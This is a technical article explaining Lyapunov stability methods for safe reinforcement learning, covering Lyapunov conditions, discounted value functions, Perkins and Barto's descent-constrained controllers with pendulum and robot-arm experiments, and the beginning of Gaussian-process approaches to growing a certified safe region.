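# Lyapunov stability methods in reinforcement learning, from Perkins and Barto to neural Lyapunov functions

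## Stability, Lyapunov functions and reinforcement learning

Lyapunov stability methods in reinforcement learning are techniques for guaranteeing that a system run by a learning controller will settle where it should and stay there. Ordinary training gives no such guarantee. The methods rely on a Lyapunov function, a scalar function of the system's state that decreases along every trajectory, much as the energy of a ball rolling on a rough floor falls until the ball stops. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the idea in an 1892 monograph on the stability of motion, and control engineers have long used it to show that a controller works. Its use on learning agents began with *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002), which restricted an agent to actions that lower a Lyapunov function known in advance.

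### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly acts on a system. At each step the system is in a state x, which for a pendulum would be its angle and angular velocity. The agent picks an action u, such as a motor torque, and incurs a cost r(x, u). (Much of the literature uses rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.) The system then moves to a next state x' = f(x, u), where f is the dynamics. A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Under a fixed policy, the state evolves according to x' = f(x, π(x)). The system and the policy together are called the closed-loop system, and stability is a property of this combination rather than of the policy alone.

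The value function V(x) of a policy is the total cost that the closed-loop system accumulates when it starts at x. Usually the cost k steps ahead is multiplied by g^k, where the discount factor g is between 0 and 1. If the dynamics are stochastic, V(x) is the expected total. The agent tries to find a policy with the lowest possible value.

The agent typically does not know f and learns what actions do by trying them, so its performance is not assured during training. Perkins and Barto point out that learning systems often perform badly at first, that the exploratory actions they need can spoil performance even after they have become competent, and that many algorithms do not improve steadily. Freezing the policy ends the exploration, but whether the frozen policy works from every state remains open and can be undecidable. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*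 (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot learn by steering at random because it would crash. The car needs to be able to recover after an exploratory action, an ability that control theory formalizes as stability.

### Lyapunov's conditions

An equilibrium is a state at which the closed-loop system stays if it starts there. A shift of coordinates puts it at the origin. The equilibrium is stable if, for every distance ε, there is a distance δ such that trajectories starting within δ of the origin remain within ε of it for all time. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, trajectories that start close enough converge to it. Both conditions matter in practice, since a robot arm that converges to its resting position could still hit a wall on the way. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the closed-loop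 system converges to the equilibrium.

No simulation can check these properties directly, since they concern infinitely long trajectories from infinitely many starting points. Lyapunov's theorem puts an inequality about a single moment in their place. In continuous time, with the closed-loop system written as dx/dt = F(x), the conditions on a function V are

V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and ∇V(x)·F(x) < 0 for every other x.

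The last expression is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. The strength of the method, as Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, puts it, is that it settles stability without solving the differential equation. Reinforcement learning mostly works in discrete steps, and there the third condition becomes

V(x') < V(x) for every x other than 0.

This is the decrease condition. If V never increases along a trajectory, the equilibrium is stable, but a trajectory may circle it forever. If V strictly decreases everywhere except at the equilibrium, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, so nearby trajectories converge to it. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) collects the theorems and their proofs.

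Sublevel sets connect the one-step inequality to a statement about all time. A sublevel set is the set of all states with V(x) ≤ c, for some number c. Suppose that this set is closed and bounded, that V and the dynamics are continuous, and that the decrease condition holds at every state in the set except the origin. The successor of a state in the set has a lower value of V, so it is also in the set. A trajectory that starts in the set therefore never leaves it.

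The state also converges to the origin. The values of V along the trajectory decrease and never go below zero, so they approach a limit. Suppose this limit were a positive number m. The state would then stay in the set where V lies between m and c, which is closed and bounded and does not contain the origin. The one-step drop V(x) − V(x') is continuous and positive on this set, so it has a smallest value d > 0. Every step would lower V by at least d, and after more than (c − m)/d steps V would be below m, which is a contradiction. The limit is therefore zero, and because V is zero only at the origin, the state converges there. This means the whole sublevel set lies inside the region of attraction, which is the form of the theorem that Berkenkamp and colleagues and most learning methods rely on.

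The set must be bounded, because otherwise V can decrease while the state diverges. Take the system x' = x³, which sends 2 to 8 and 8 to 512, and the function V(x) = x²/(1 + x⁴), which is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. Along this trajectory, V falls from 0.235 to 0.016 and continues towards zero. The decrease condition holds throughout the set where V ≤ 0.3, but that set is unbounded and the state grows without limit inside it. To guarantee convergence from every starting state, Bof and colleagues therefore require V to grow without limit as the state moves away from the origin.

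Under mild conditions, a stable system always has a Lyapunov function. Kellett traces the history of the converse theorems that establish this. José Luis Massera and Jaroslav Kurzweil showed almost simultaneously in the mid-1950s that an asymptotically stable equilibrium has a smooth Lyapunov function. So when a search finds no Lyapunov function for a policy that does stabilise its system, one exists and the search has missed it. Massera's proof builds the function by adding up a measure of the state's distance from the origin along the entire future trajectory. This is little help in finding the function, because it requires the trajectories that Lyapunov's method was meant to avoid computing.

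For a linear system x' = Ax, a Lyapunov function can be found with algebra. One picks any positive definite matrix Q and solves AᵀPA − P = −Q for P. The solution is positive definite exactly when the system is stable, and V(x) = xᵀPx is then a Lyapunov function. No such method exists for nonlinear systems, which later led researchers to train neural networks as Lyapunov functions.

### A worked example

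Suppose a system has a single state variable x, and its next state is x' = 1.2x + u, where u is the control input. Without control (u = 0), its distance from the origin grows by a fifth at every step. The policy is u = −0.7x, clipped to the range from −0.5 to 0.5, as if a motor had a maximum force. The candidate Lyapunov function, which has been proposed but not yet proven to meet the Lyapunov conditions, is V(x) = x².

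The system is symmetric, so it is enough to check positive x. Up to x = 0.5/0.7, about 0.71, the motor's limit has no effect, so x' = 0.5x and V drops to a quarter of its value. Above that point the motor pushes with its full 0.5, so x' = 1.2x − 0.5, and V falls if x' lies between −x and x. The lower bound, 1.2x − 0.5 > −x, holds throughout this range because x exceeds 0.23, and the upper bound, 1.2x − 0.5 < x, holds when x is below 2.5. So V falls for every nonzero x with absolute value below 2.5.

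At x = 2.5 the motor exactly cancels the drift, since 1.2 × 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.5, so this is another equilibrium. It is unstable, because a small offset e from it becomes 1.2e at the next step. A start at 2.4 gives 2.38, then 2.356, and after sixteen steps the state is back in the range where the motor is strong enough to halve it each time. A start at 2.6 gives 2.62, then 2.644, and is beyond 6 after twenty steps. The region of attraction is the interval between −2.5 and 2.5, and the sublevel sets of x² with c below 6.25 fill it. They fit this well because the state has only one dimension. In higher dimensions, the sublevel sets of a given V rarely have the shape of the true region, so the largest one that passes the test usually covers only part of it.

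When the policy is not fixed, we can look for a control Lyapunov function, which some available action can decrease at every state of interest. With actions limited to the range from −0.5 to 0.5, x² is a control Lyapunov function for |x| < 2.5. At x = 1, any action from −0.5 up to (but not including) −0.2 lowers it, and at x = 2, any action from −0.5 up to (but not including) −0.4 does. At x = 2.5, no action does. For larger x, even the action −0.5 leads to 1.2x − 0.5, which is farther from zero than x, so no policy can enlarge the region that the clipped policy already has.

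In the same example, an agent at x = 2.2 that explores by doing nothing for one step arrives at 2.64, and no later action can bring it back. If the agent explores only among actions that lower x², it still converges, provided that each step lowers x² by at least some fixed amount until the state is close to the origin. Kellett credits Eduardo Sontag with the corresponding result that a control Lyapunov function exists whenever a system can be steered asymptotically to the origin.

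### Value functions as Lyapunov functions

Massera's construction, a sum of distances along the future trajectory, has the form of a value function. Reinforcement learning already computes value functions, so the agent might obtain a Lyapunov function without a separate construction.

Without discounting the answer is nearly yes. Write r(x) for the cost under the policy. The total cost from x is the cost now plus the total from the next state, V(x) = r(x) + V(x'), and therefore

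V(x') = V(x) − r(x).

If the cost is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else, V falls at every step by the cost just incurred. V must also be finite and continuous. Finiteness is the main condition, because an infinite sum of positive costs can be finite only if the costs approach zero.

Berkenkamp and colleagues use this fact to obtain the Lyapunov function for their experiments. They state it for value functions in reinforcement learning generally, provided that the cost is strictly positive away from the origin. (Their paper prints the inequality with its sign reversed; V(x) should be at least V(x').) But the identity they start from has no discount factor, while the policy described in the same paper minimises discounted cost. This gap is common and easy to miss, since most reinforcement learning uses discounting. *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs*,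 a 2024 paper on a standard method for computing policies, observes that the large majority of stability results for such methods cover only undiscounted costs.

With a discount factor the identity becomes V(x) = r(x) + gV(x'), and a line of algebra gives the change over one step:

V(x') − V(x) = [(1 − g)V(x) − r(x)]/g.

So V falls only where r(x) exceeds (1 − g)V(x). The quantity 1/(1 − g) is roughly the number of steps ahead the agent considers, 10 for g = 0.9 and 100 for g = 0.99. For V to fall, the total discounted future cost must be less than the present step's cost multiplied by this number. *Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (2026) gives a similar inequality for continuous time with random disturbances, in which the running cost must exceed the discount rate times the value by a margin proportional to the value, up to a constant.

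A closed-loop system can diverge and violate the condition even though its value function is finite. Let x' = 1.05x, with cost x² and g = 0.9. The state grows by 5 per cent at every step, but discounting shrinks later costs slightly faster than this growth raises them. Each term of the discounted sum is 0.9 × 1.05² = 0.99225 times the one before, so the sum is finite and V(x) = x²/(1 − 0.99225), or about 129x². The condition fails everywhere because (1 − g)V is about 12.9x², while the cost is only x². V rises by about a tenth at each step. With g above 0.907, the sum would be infinite.

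de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, explain what such a V does certify. For linear systems with quadratic costs, the discounted value function is a Lyapunov function for a different system, one whose every step is √g times the real one. In the example that factor turns 1.05 into 0.996, and the fictitious system converges.

### Optimal policies that do not stabilise

A policy that minimises the discounted cost can still fail to stabilise the system. Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, where the system is x' = 2x + u and the cost is x² + u². The optimal policy stabilises the origin only if the discount factor g is above 1/3. At g = 0.2 the optimal action is about −0.62x, which leaves the state growing by 38 per cent a step, because control adds to the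 cost immediately while the cost of later growth is heavily discounted.

A policy can be stable even when its stability is hard to prove from the value function. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, rework the example using a test from the 2017 paper that adds a quadratic term to V. The test succeeds only for g above 0.809. They lower this threshold to 0.623 by requiring a decrease in a weighted average over the next two steps instead of at each step.

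De Brusse and colleagues describe a two-dimensional system that is stable without control. The optimal controller keeps it stable when the discount factor g is below 0.02, destabilises it when g is between 0.02 and 0.12, and makes it stable again above 0.12. Raising the discount factor a little therefore does not always restore stability, though raising it close enough to 1 does. An earlier test based on the value function V confirms stability for this system only when g is at least 0.97. Their own, less restrictive test does so from 0.30, and adding a suitable quadratic term to V gives the exact answer.

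*Stabilization with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2016) gives a stability condition for nonlinear systems that one can sometimes check without knowing the value function V. If V(x) is at most C times the smallest possible one-step cost at x, and C is below 1/(1 − g), where g is the discount factor, then V is a Lyapunov function and the optimal policy stabilises the equilibrium. To bound C, it is enough to know how quickly some controller could bring the state towards the equilibrium. Suppose the cost is the squared distance from the equilibrium, and some controller keeps the distance after k steps below 2 × 0.8^k times its starting value. The paper's formula then guarantees stability for g above 0.893.

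Such conditions are conservative. In the paper's two-dimensional example, this test works down to g = 0.846, but V remains a Lyapunov function down to about 0.334, and the closed-loop system is stable down to about 0.311. For g between the last two values, V increases at some states even though every trajectory converges. A value function that fails the decrease condition therefore no longer gives evidence of stability, but the system may still be stable.

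The broadest result, by Postoyan and colleagues, covers general nonlinear systems under two assumptions, which *Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time systems with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2017) restates compactly. First, the optimal cost must have a bound that depends only on the distance from the equilibrium and is the same for all discount factors. Second, the cost must detect the state, meaning that the state cannot stay far from the equilibrium while the cost stays small. Together these assumptions imply semiglobal practical stability. For any large ball of starting states and any small ball around the equilibrium, there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every g between the threshold and 1, the optimal policy brings all trajectories from the large ball into the small one and keeps them there. The trajectories need not converge to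 the equilibrium itself, but under stronger assumptions the system is asymptotically stable.

These results assume known dynamics and an exactly optimal policy, and Postoyan (2021) says explicitly in *Dynamical systems controlled by value iteration* that the dynamics are known and nothing is learned. A trained agent has only an approximate policy and an approximate value function. Gaitsgory and colleagues partly address this in their 2016 paper by showing how much suboptimality the argument tolerates. The error at each state can be as large as a fraction of V(x), provided that the fraction is below 1/C − (1 − g), which is 4 per cent when C = 20 and g = 0.99. If a fixed error remains near the equilibrium, the state converges to a neighbourhood whose size depends on that error. But applying the bound requires knowing the error at every state, and an agent that has visited only some states doesn't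 know it. Its value function is therefore only a candidate Lyapunov function, and the decrease condition still has to be proved.

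## Choosing only among controllers that descend a known Lyapunov function

A designer can spare the agent this proof by supplying a Lyapunov function before learning starts and letting the agent choose only among actions that lower it. A group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst developed the idea between 2000 and 2002. Sascha Engelbrecht began the work as a postdoctoral researcher in Andrew Barto's laboratory, and Theodore Perkins wrote a doctoral thesis on it.

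In their method, the designer writes a few controllers, each a fixed rule that computes motor torque from the state, and the agent learns only which controller to use in which state. Each action runs one controller for a short time, usually a second. If every controller lowers the Lyapunov function, then any sequence of choices lowers it too, even a random one. The guarantee therefore holds from the first trial and does not depend on the learning algorithm. This was valuable because the algorithms had few guarantees of their own. Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, note that Q-learning, a popular method that estimates the future cost of each action in each state, can diverge when a function approximator such as a neural network stores the estimates.

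### Earlier attempts to make exploration safe

Barto's laboratory had already tried something similar in 1994. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning*, Singh, Barto and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach a goal as fast as possible without touching the walls. They gave it two ready-made policies. Each follows the slope of a harmonic function, a smooth function of position with no local minimum where the robot could get stuck. One policy steers away from walls at right angles, and the other runs parallel to them. The robot learned only a number between 0 and 1 for each state, which set the proportions for mixing the two policies.

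In an environment of two rooms joined by a corridor, this agent needed 100 trials to perform as well as an agent choosing raw accelerations did after more than 20,000. The raw-acceleration agent crashed into the walls more than 200 times, but its final solution was 6 per cent better. The safety proof assumes that the robot can change its velocity at will, so it does not strictly cover the simulated robot, whose acceleration was limited.

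*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) dates the use of Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning from Perkins's work, although the harmonic functions of 1994 already served the same purpose, and Perkins and Barto describe them as Lyapunov functions. Perkins and Barto also warn that mixing controllers does not carry over to other problems, because a blend of two controllers that descend different Lyapunov functions generally keeps the useful properties of neither. Their own method avoids this by switching between controllers that all descend the same function.

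Other researchers protected their agents differently. Huber and Grupen (1997), in *Learning to Coordinate Controllers*, had a four-legged robot learn a turning gait by choosing which low-level controllers to activate. The robot could not choose actions that would break basic safety rules, but nothing ensured that it would succeed at its task. Kretchmar (2000), in *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory*, kept a neural-network controller stable even while its weights were changing. Robust control theory is used to prove that a controller works for every system within a stated margin of a model, and Kretchmar counted the network's nonlinearity and changing weights as part of that margin. This approach can handle partly unknown dynamics, which Perkins and Barto's method cannot, but they point out that it works only with limited kinds of systems and learning agents.

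### Three designs

The 2000 report proposes three ways to combine a learning agent with a Lyapunov function, which differ in how much freedom the agent has. This section writes the Lyapunov function as L to distinguish it from the value function V.

- In the always-descend design, the agent may use only actions that lower L by at least a fixed amount Δ in each time step.
- In the never-ascend design, the agent may use any action that does not raise L. At random steps, with a fixed probability, a controller that is sure to lower L by Δ takes over.
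- In the unconstrained design, the agent may do anything, and the descending controller again takes over at random steps.

Suppose that L must fall by 4Δ before the system reaches its target, that the descending controller takes over with probability 0.1 at each step, and that the agent is as unhelpful as its design permits. Under the always-descend design, the system reaches the target in four steps. Under the never-ascend design, it keeps its progress between takeovers, so it needs four takeovers in total, which take 40 steps on average. An unconstrained agent can undo all progress between takeovers, so the system needs four takeovers in a row, which take 11,110 steps on average.

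Perkins and colleagues call all three designs stable, by which they mean that the state enters a target region at some finite time with probability one. Unlike Lyapunov stability, this allows the state to stray far from the target on the way, even if it starts nearby, and to leave the target after reaching it. Only the two designs that never raise L extend directly to tasks in which the state must approach a point or stay close to it. Once the state enters a sublevel set of L, these designs keep it there, whereas an unconstrained agent may leave any region.

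The group tried all three designs on a pendulum that had to swing up close to vertical, in 20 runs of 100,000 learning trials each. With takeovers at one step in a hundred, the always-descend and never-ascend agents performed almost identically early on, and the unconstrained agent did much worse. By the end of training, however, the unconstrained agent was the fastest in tests without exploration, beating the fixed descending controller by about 6 per cent. The group suggested letting the takeover probability shrink towards zero during training, so that each trial keeps its guarantee while the agent becomes free in the limit. They also noted that any controller that seems to work well could replace the learning agent. Later agents that fall back on a known stabilising controller, such as the one in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026), have the same structure.

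### Two theorems about arrival

The 2002 paper relies on two theorems, one for systems in which every action is certain to descend the Lyapunov function and one for systems in which descent is possible but not certain.

Let T be a set of goal states, let L be a function that is positive at every state outside T, and let Δ be a fixed positive number. Suppose that from every state outside T, every action available to the agent leads either into T or to a state where L is lower by at least Δ. Then from any state x outside T, the system enters T within L(x)/Δ steps, rounded up. For example, if L(x) is 0.95 and Δ is 0.3, the system enters T within four steps.

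To prove this by contradiction, let k be L(x)/Δ rounded up, and suppose that the system is still outside T after k steps. Each step has lowered L by at least Δ, so L is now at most L(x) − kΔ, which is zero or less. This contradicts the fact that L is positive everywhere outside T.

The theorem requires less of L than the usual definition of a Lyapunov function. L does not have to be zero at an equilibrium, T does not have to contain an equilibrium, and neither L nor the dynamics have to be continuous. However, each step must lower L by at least a fixed amount Δ, which is stricter than requiring L to decrease. Without a fixed amount, L could fall from 2 to 1.5 to 1.25 and so on without ever passing 1. Under a fixed policy, continuity can guarantee a smallest drop, but that continuity is missing when an agent switches controllers unpredictably, so the designer has to establish the drop for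 every available controller. The descent condition also provides a safety property, because the state stays in the sublevel set of L in which it started until it reaches T.

Random disturbances can make it impossible to guarantee descent at every step, so for such systems Perkins and Barto require only a chance of descent. Call an action good if it has a probability of at least p of entering T or lowering L by Δ. Suppose that L is at most U everywhere outside T, and that at each step outside T the agent picks a good action with probability at least q, regardless of what has happened before. Then the system eventually enters T with probability one, and the probability that it has not done so after k steps is bounded by a quantity that shrinks exponentially with k.

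To prove this, let n be U/Δ rounded up. Since L never exceeds U, n descents in a row bring the system into T from anywhere. All n steps in a block are descents with probability at least (pq)ⁿ, so the system fails to reach T during the block with probability at most 1 − (pq)ⁿ. The probability that it fails in m successive blocks is at most (1 − (pq)ⁿ)ᵐ, which goes to zero as m grows.

The exponential bound can converge extremely slowly. If the system needs four descents in a row and each has a guaranteed chance of 0.1, a block of four steps is guaranteed to succeed with a probability of only 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. A trial of 900 steps contains 225 such blocks, so the theorem guarantees only about a 2 per cent chance of arrival within the trial. Raising this to 99 per cent takes about 184,000 steps. An actual agent will usually do far better, because the calculation assumes that every step without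 a guaranteed descent wipes out all earlier progress. The theorem has to allow for this worst case because it treats the learner as a black box.

### Pumping energy into a pendulum

The main example in the 2002 paper is a pendulum that starts at rest, hanging down, and must come to rest upright in the shortest possible time. With mass, length and gravity all set to one, and with the angle θ measured from the upright position, the angular velocity ω changes at the rate

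dω/dt = sin θ + u,

where u is the motor's torque. The torque cannot exceed 0.225 in either direction, which is enough to hold the pendulum about 13 degrees away from hanging and no further. The pendulum must therefore swing back and forth and gain energy with each swing. Its mechanical energy is

E = 1 + cos θ + ω²/2,

which is 0 when it hangs at rest and 2 when it stands upright at rest. The rate of change of E is −ω sin θ + ω(sin θ + u), which simplifies to ωu. Gravity drops out, and a torque in the direction of motion always adds energy.

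Perkins and Barto choose L = 2 − E. The goal set is all states with energy exactly 2, because from any of them the pendulum approaches the upright position with the motor off. This L is zero along a whole curve of states and does not measure how close the pendulum is to upright.

The design also shows how convergence can occur without Lyapunov stability. When the motor is off, a pendulum with an energy of 2 that is just past upright and moving away swings all the way round before it approaches upright again from the other side. A pendulum with slightly too much energy passes the top and keeps rotating. In the simulation, which advanced in 0.01-second steps, the pendulum normally overshot the required energy, usually by about 0.0001. Perkins and Barto therefore replaced the motor-off phase with a small braking torque that removed the excess.

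Applying the theorem on certain descent requires controllers that raise the energy by a minimum amount in every second, whatever the starting state. Full torque in the direction of motion does not guarantee this, because energy rises at the rate |ω||u|, which is close to zero when the pendulum is almost still. A pendulum that slows down near an angle where the torque balances gravity has almost no acceleration, so it can linger there and gain almost no energy. The paper's controller, called modified energy ascent, avoids this by halving the torque when the speed is below 0.1 and the pendulum is near such an angle. The torque then no longer balances gravity, so the pendulum has to accelerate.

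An appendix to the 2000 report shows why this is sufficient. Consider a stretch of h seconds in which the torque varies continuously and is at least w in size, and in which the acceleration is at least a in size. The acceleration cannot change sign without passing through zero, so the velocity moves in one direction only. It crosses the range from −ε to ε in at most 2ε/a seconds. For the rest of the stretch, the speed is at least ε, so the energy rises by at least

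wε(h − 2ε/a).

This amount of energy is positive if ε is small enough, and it does not depend on where the pendulum started. If each second contains such a stretch, the pendulum gains at least this much energy per second.

### The pendulum experiments

Perkins and Barto compared four agents, each relying less on the Lyapunov analysis than the one before. In Experiment 1, the agent could choose only between modified energy ascent at full strength and at half strength, so every action descended L. In Experiment 2, it could also apply a constant full torque in either direction. In Experiment 3, it had only the constant torques. In Experiment 4, it had the constant torques and a standard controller for balancing near the top, and it had to bring the pendulum to within 0.01 of the upright, motionless state. The other three only had to bring the pendulum to an energy of 2, after which it coasted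 to the top.

All four learned with Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning, and chose a random action 10 per cent of the time. Each of the 25 runs had 20,000 learning trials, and a test trial without learning or exploration followed each learning trial. Trials ended after 900 time steps, about 50 times as long as a good swing-up takes. The test results were as follows.

| Experiment | Reached the top in first ten tests | Mean time, first ten tests | Mean time, last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
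|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: descent certain | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| 2: descent optional | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s | timed out |
| 3: constant torques | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s | timed out |
| 4: least prior knowledge | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s | timed out |

Only the agent that had to descend succeeded in every trial. At first it performed about as well as a fixed strategy of full-strength energy ascent followed by coasting, which takes 24.83 seconds. Learning then cut that time by 15 per cent. Because its early trials were short, the agent also learned much faster in simulated time.

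The agent with optional descent had a guarantee only during learning, because the guarantee depended on random exploration, which is normally a source of danger. The agent occasionally chose actions at random, so there was always some chance that it would raise the energy for enough steps in a row. During a test it always took the action it currently believed best, and a mistaken estimate could make it choose the same constant torque forever. A constant torque of 0.225 only shifts the pendulum's resting point, so a pendulum that starts from rest swings between hanging straight down and about 26 degrees to one side and never gets any higher.

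The guarantee during learning was nevertheless very weak. Perkins and Barto put the chance of a descending action at 0.1 per step, but only two of the four actions are sure to descend, so random exploration alone gives a chance of 0.05. While the pendulum's energy is below 2, its speed cannot exceed 2, and one second of full torque adds at most 0.45 to the energy. The theorem therefore requires at least five descents in a row to cover the full range from 0 to 2, and the probability of success it guarantees in a block of five steps is at most about one in three million. Yet the longest learning trial lasted 80.9 seconds. The agent succeeded mostly because of what it had learned and how the pendulum behaved, about which the theorem makes no assumptions.

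At the end of training, the order in the tests was reversed. The agent that had to descend took 21.0 seconds, while the agent with the least prior knowledge took 18.7. Part of this difference comes from the rule that energy must always rise. Near the end of each swing the pendulum is slow and gains little energy, so it is quicker overall to push against the motion, lose a little energy and turn round sooner. The constrained agent could only approximate this by switching to half torque. The agents in Experiments 2 and 3 could brake, which saved them 1.2 and 1.5 seconds. The agent in Experiment 4 saved a further 0.8 seconds because it did not have to coast after reaching an energy of 2 and could drive the pendulum to the top under power.

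How much the descent rule hurts performance also depends on whether exploration stops. In the last 1,000 learning trials, when all four agents were still choosing at random a tenth of the time, the constrained agent averaged 21.2 seconds and the others 21.0, 21.4 and 22.3. On this task, the rule therefore did almost no harm to the performance of an agent that continues to learn while in use.

A guarantee with probability one can mean little in practice, as a version of the task with random disturbances shows. Perkins and Barto added noise to the pendulum's angle and counted how many of 999 seconds it spent more than about 30 degrees from upright. Under any controller, the noise alone carries the pendulum into the upright region infinitely often with probability one. Yet an agent limited to constant torques or no torque averaged 922 seconds outside the region in its first test, and even after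 200 learning trials the pendulum was never upright in some of its tests. An agent whose controllers steered the energy towards 2 whenever the pendulum was outside the region averaged 468 seconds in its first test, and its worst test in all 25 runs was 635 seconds. In the last 100 trials the two agents averaged 193 and 203 seconds, so here the Lyapunov-based controllers did not hold back final performance.

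### A three-joint arm

The paper's other task has a six-dimensional state. A simulated three-joint arm must move from one of nine starting positions to a horizontal, fully extended position and stop there. The cost combines the squared distance from this position with the squared torque beyond what is needed to hold the arm still.

Perkins and Barto obtained the Lyapunov function from a standard robotics method that uses part of the motor torque to cancel gravity and the other nonlinear forces, so that the arm behaves like a linear system. For linear systems, a textbook procedure gives both a controller that brings the arm to the goal and a quadratic Lyapunov function that proves it. The resulting movements are safe, but the agent had room to improve on them because they are wasteful: the motors work against the arm's natural dynamics instead of using them.

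The agent could choose among five controllers: the standard one, a faster version, a gentler version, and two that move the arm to folded positions away from the goal. Folding makes the arm easier to swing round its first joint, but it can raise L. Perkins and Barto therefore let the four additional controllers act only while L is at least 0.1 and falling by at least 0.1 per second. Otherwise the standard controller takes over. The same method can turn any controller into a descending one if the designer knows the dynamics well enough to compute how fast L is changing and already has one controller that always descends.

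One agent chose among the wrapped controllers and another among the original ones. Both controlled the arm with and without random disturbances. Each of the 25 runs had 1,000 rounds, and each round consisted of a learning trial and a test trial from all nine starting positions. The table gives the costs.

| | Descent required | Descent optional | Required, with noise | Optional, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
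| Mean, tests in first 10 rounds | 445 | 2,219 | 458 | 1,168 |
| Mean, tests in last 100 rounds | 320 | 284 | 327 | 308 |
| Mean, learning in last 100 rounds | 353 | 442 | 360 | 474 |
| Worst single test trial | 2,412 | 244,510 | 2,488 | 244,580 |

The worst test of the agent without the descent rule had about a hundred times the cost of the constrained agent's worst test. A few tests this bad account for most of the unconstrained agent's early average cost of 2,219, which has a margin of error of 1,900. After training, the rule had a much smaller effect on the average, raising the cost without noise from 284 to 320, or by 13 per cent. Both agents' final costs were well below the standard controller's 434 when used alone.

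In pilot experiments, agents with simple constant torques were practically unable to bring the arm to its goal, so Perkins and Barto gave the unconstrained agent expert controllers as well. This makes the comparison more informative than one with a naive agent. Without noise, three of the agent's five controllers could each reach the goal from any starting position if used alone. Some of its tests still timed out because it switched between controllers without making overall progress toward the goal. Having controllers that can each reach the goal is therefore not enough, and the guarantee depends on all of them descending the same Lyapunov function.

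The constrained agent had a lower cost during learning, even at the end, with 353 against the other agent's 442. This is probably because its random actions still moved the arm towards the goal as measured by L, while a random action by the other agent could send the arm to a folded position for a second.

### What the designer has to know

The method works only if someone has found a suitable Lyapunov function, and Perkins and Barto concede that this may not be easy. For both of their tasks, they could take one from well-known engineering. They used energy for the pendulum and the quadratic function of a linear design for the arm. They expect the approach to suit mainly tasks where control engineers already use Lyapunov functions, such as bringing a system to a set point, holding it there or making it follow a path. Choosing the controllers also takes skill. *Safe Reinforcement Learning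 for Continuous Spaces through Lyapunov-Constrained Behavior* (2011) later removed some of this work by letting the agent choose from a continuous range of actions within the stability region. Its solution was comparable to that of the best hand-picked set of discrete actions.

Requiring every action to descend L can reduce performance in principle as well as in the experiments. L defines which states count as progress, and the optimal route to the goal may not make progress by that measure at every step. The designer who picks L rules out some good policies without knowing which, and further training cannot recover them. Relaxing the rule, as in the never-ascend design, does not solve this, because pushing against the pendulum's motion raises L. Only the unconstrained design allows such moves, and its worst case is far slower.

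The proofs also require the designer to know the dynamics, which undermines part of the motivation, as Perkins and Barto acknowledge. If the system's equations are available, an agent can learn in simulation, where failure does no harm, and safety during learning no longer matters. The designer would still want to know that the finished policy works, and the descent rule provides that assurance. Lyapunov functions also have a computational use. In *Heuristic Search in Infinite State Spaces Guided by Lyapunov Analysis*, Perkins and Barto (2001) apply the same reasoning to search algorithms such as A*, which may run forever when there are infinitely many states, and show how a Lyapunov function can prove that a solution exists and that the search will find it.

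Safe exploration matters most on a physical system whose behaviour the designer does not fully know, but the group experimented only in simulations that used the same equations as the proofs. For unknown systems, Perkins and Barto propose a robust control Lyapunov function, a single function that some action can lower whichever system in a known class the agent faces. They conjecture that their method would then work essentially unchanged, with the agent learning online which system it has and how to control it efficiently. The designer would still have to specify the class in advance and find one function that works for every system in it.

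## Growing a safe region with Gaussian-process models

Perkins and Barto's guarantee holds only if the designer's equations match the real system. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) removed this requirement for systems with a fixed policy. The method starts with an approximate model and a small region assumed to be safe. It takes measurements inside that region and enlarges the region as the measurements make the model more accurate. In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the method so that it also improves the policy.

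The clipped controller from the earlier worked example shows why this can work. The next state is 1.2x + u, and the action u is −0.7x, limited to the range from −0.5 to 0.5. Suppose the designer knows the coefficient 1.2 only to within 0.05. Once x exceeds 0.71, the motor pushes with its full 0.5, so the next state is at most 1.25x − 0.5, which is less than x as long as x is below 2.0. So x² falls for every coefficient in the range whenever |x| is below 2.0, and the designer can certify this region without knowing the true coefficient.

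If measurements narrow the range to 0.01 on either side, the worst case becomes 1.21x − 0.5 and the certified region extends to about 2.38. For any uncertainty e below 0.5, the limit is 0.5/(0.2 + e), which approaches the true limit of 2.5 as e shrinks. The designer can take all the measurements in states that are already certified.

### Predictions with error bars

In the example, only one number is unknown. For an unknown function, a Gaussian process can supply the range. Berkenkamp and colleagues write the next state as h(x, u) + g(x, u), where h is the known model and g is its error. A kernel k(z, z') specifies how closely the errors at two state-action pairs z and z' should resemble each other, and typically falls as the pairs move apart. Given measured errors y at n pairs, with noise of variance s², the Gaussian process predicts the error at any other pair z and gives a variance for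 the prediction:

μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k(z)

Here k(z) lists the kernel values between z and the measured pairs, and the matrix K holds the kernel values among the measured pairs.

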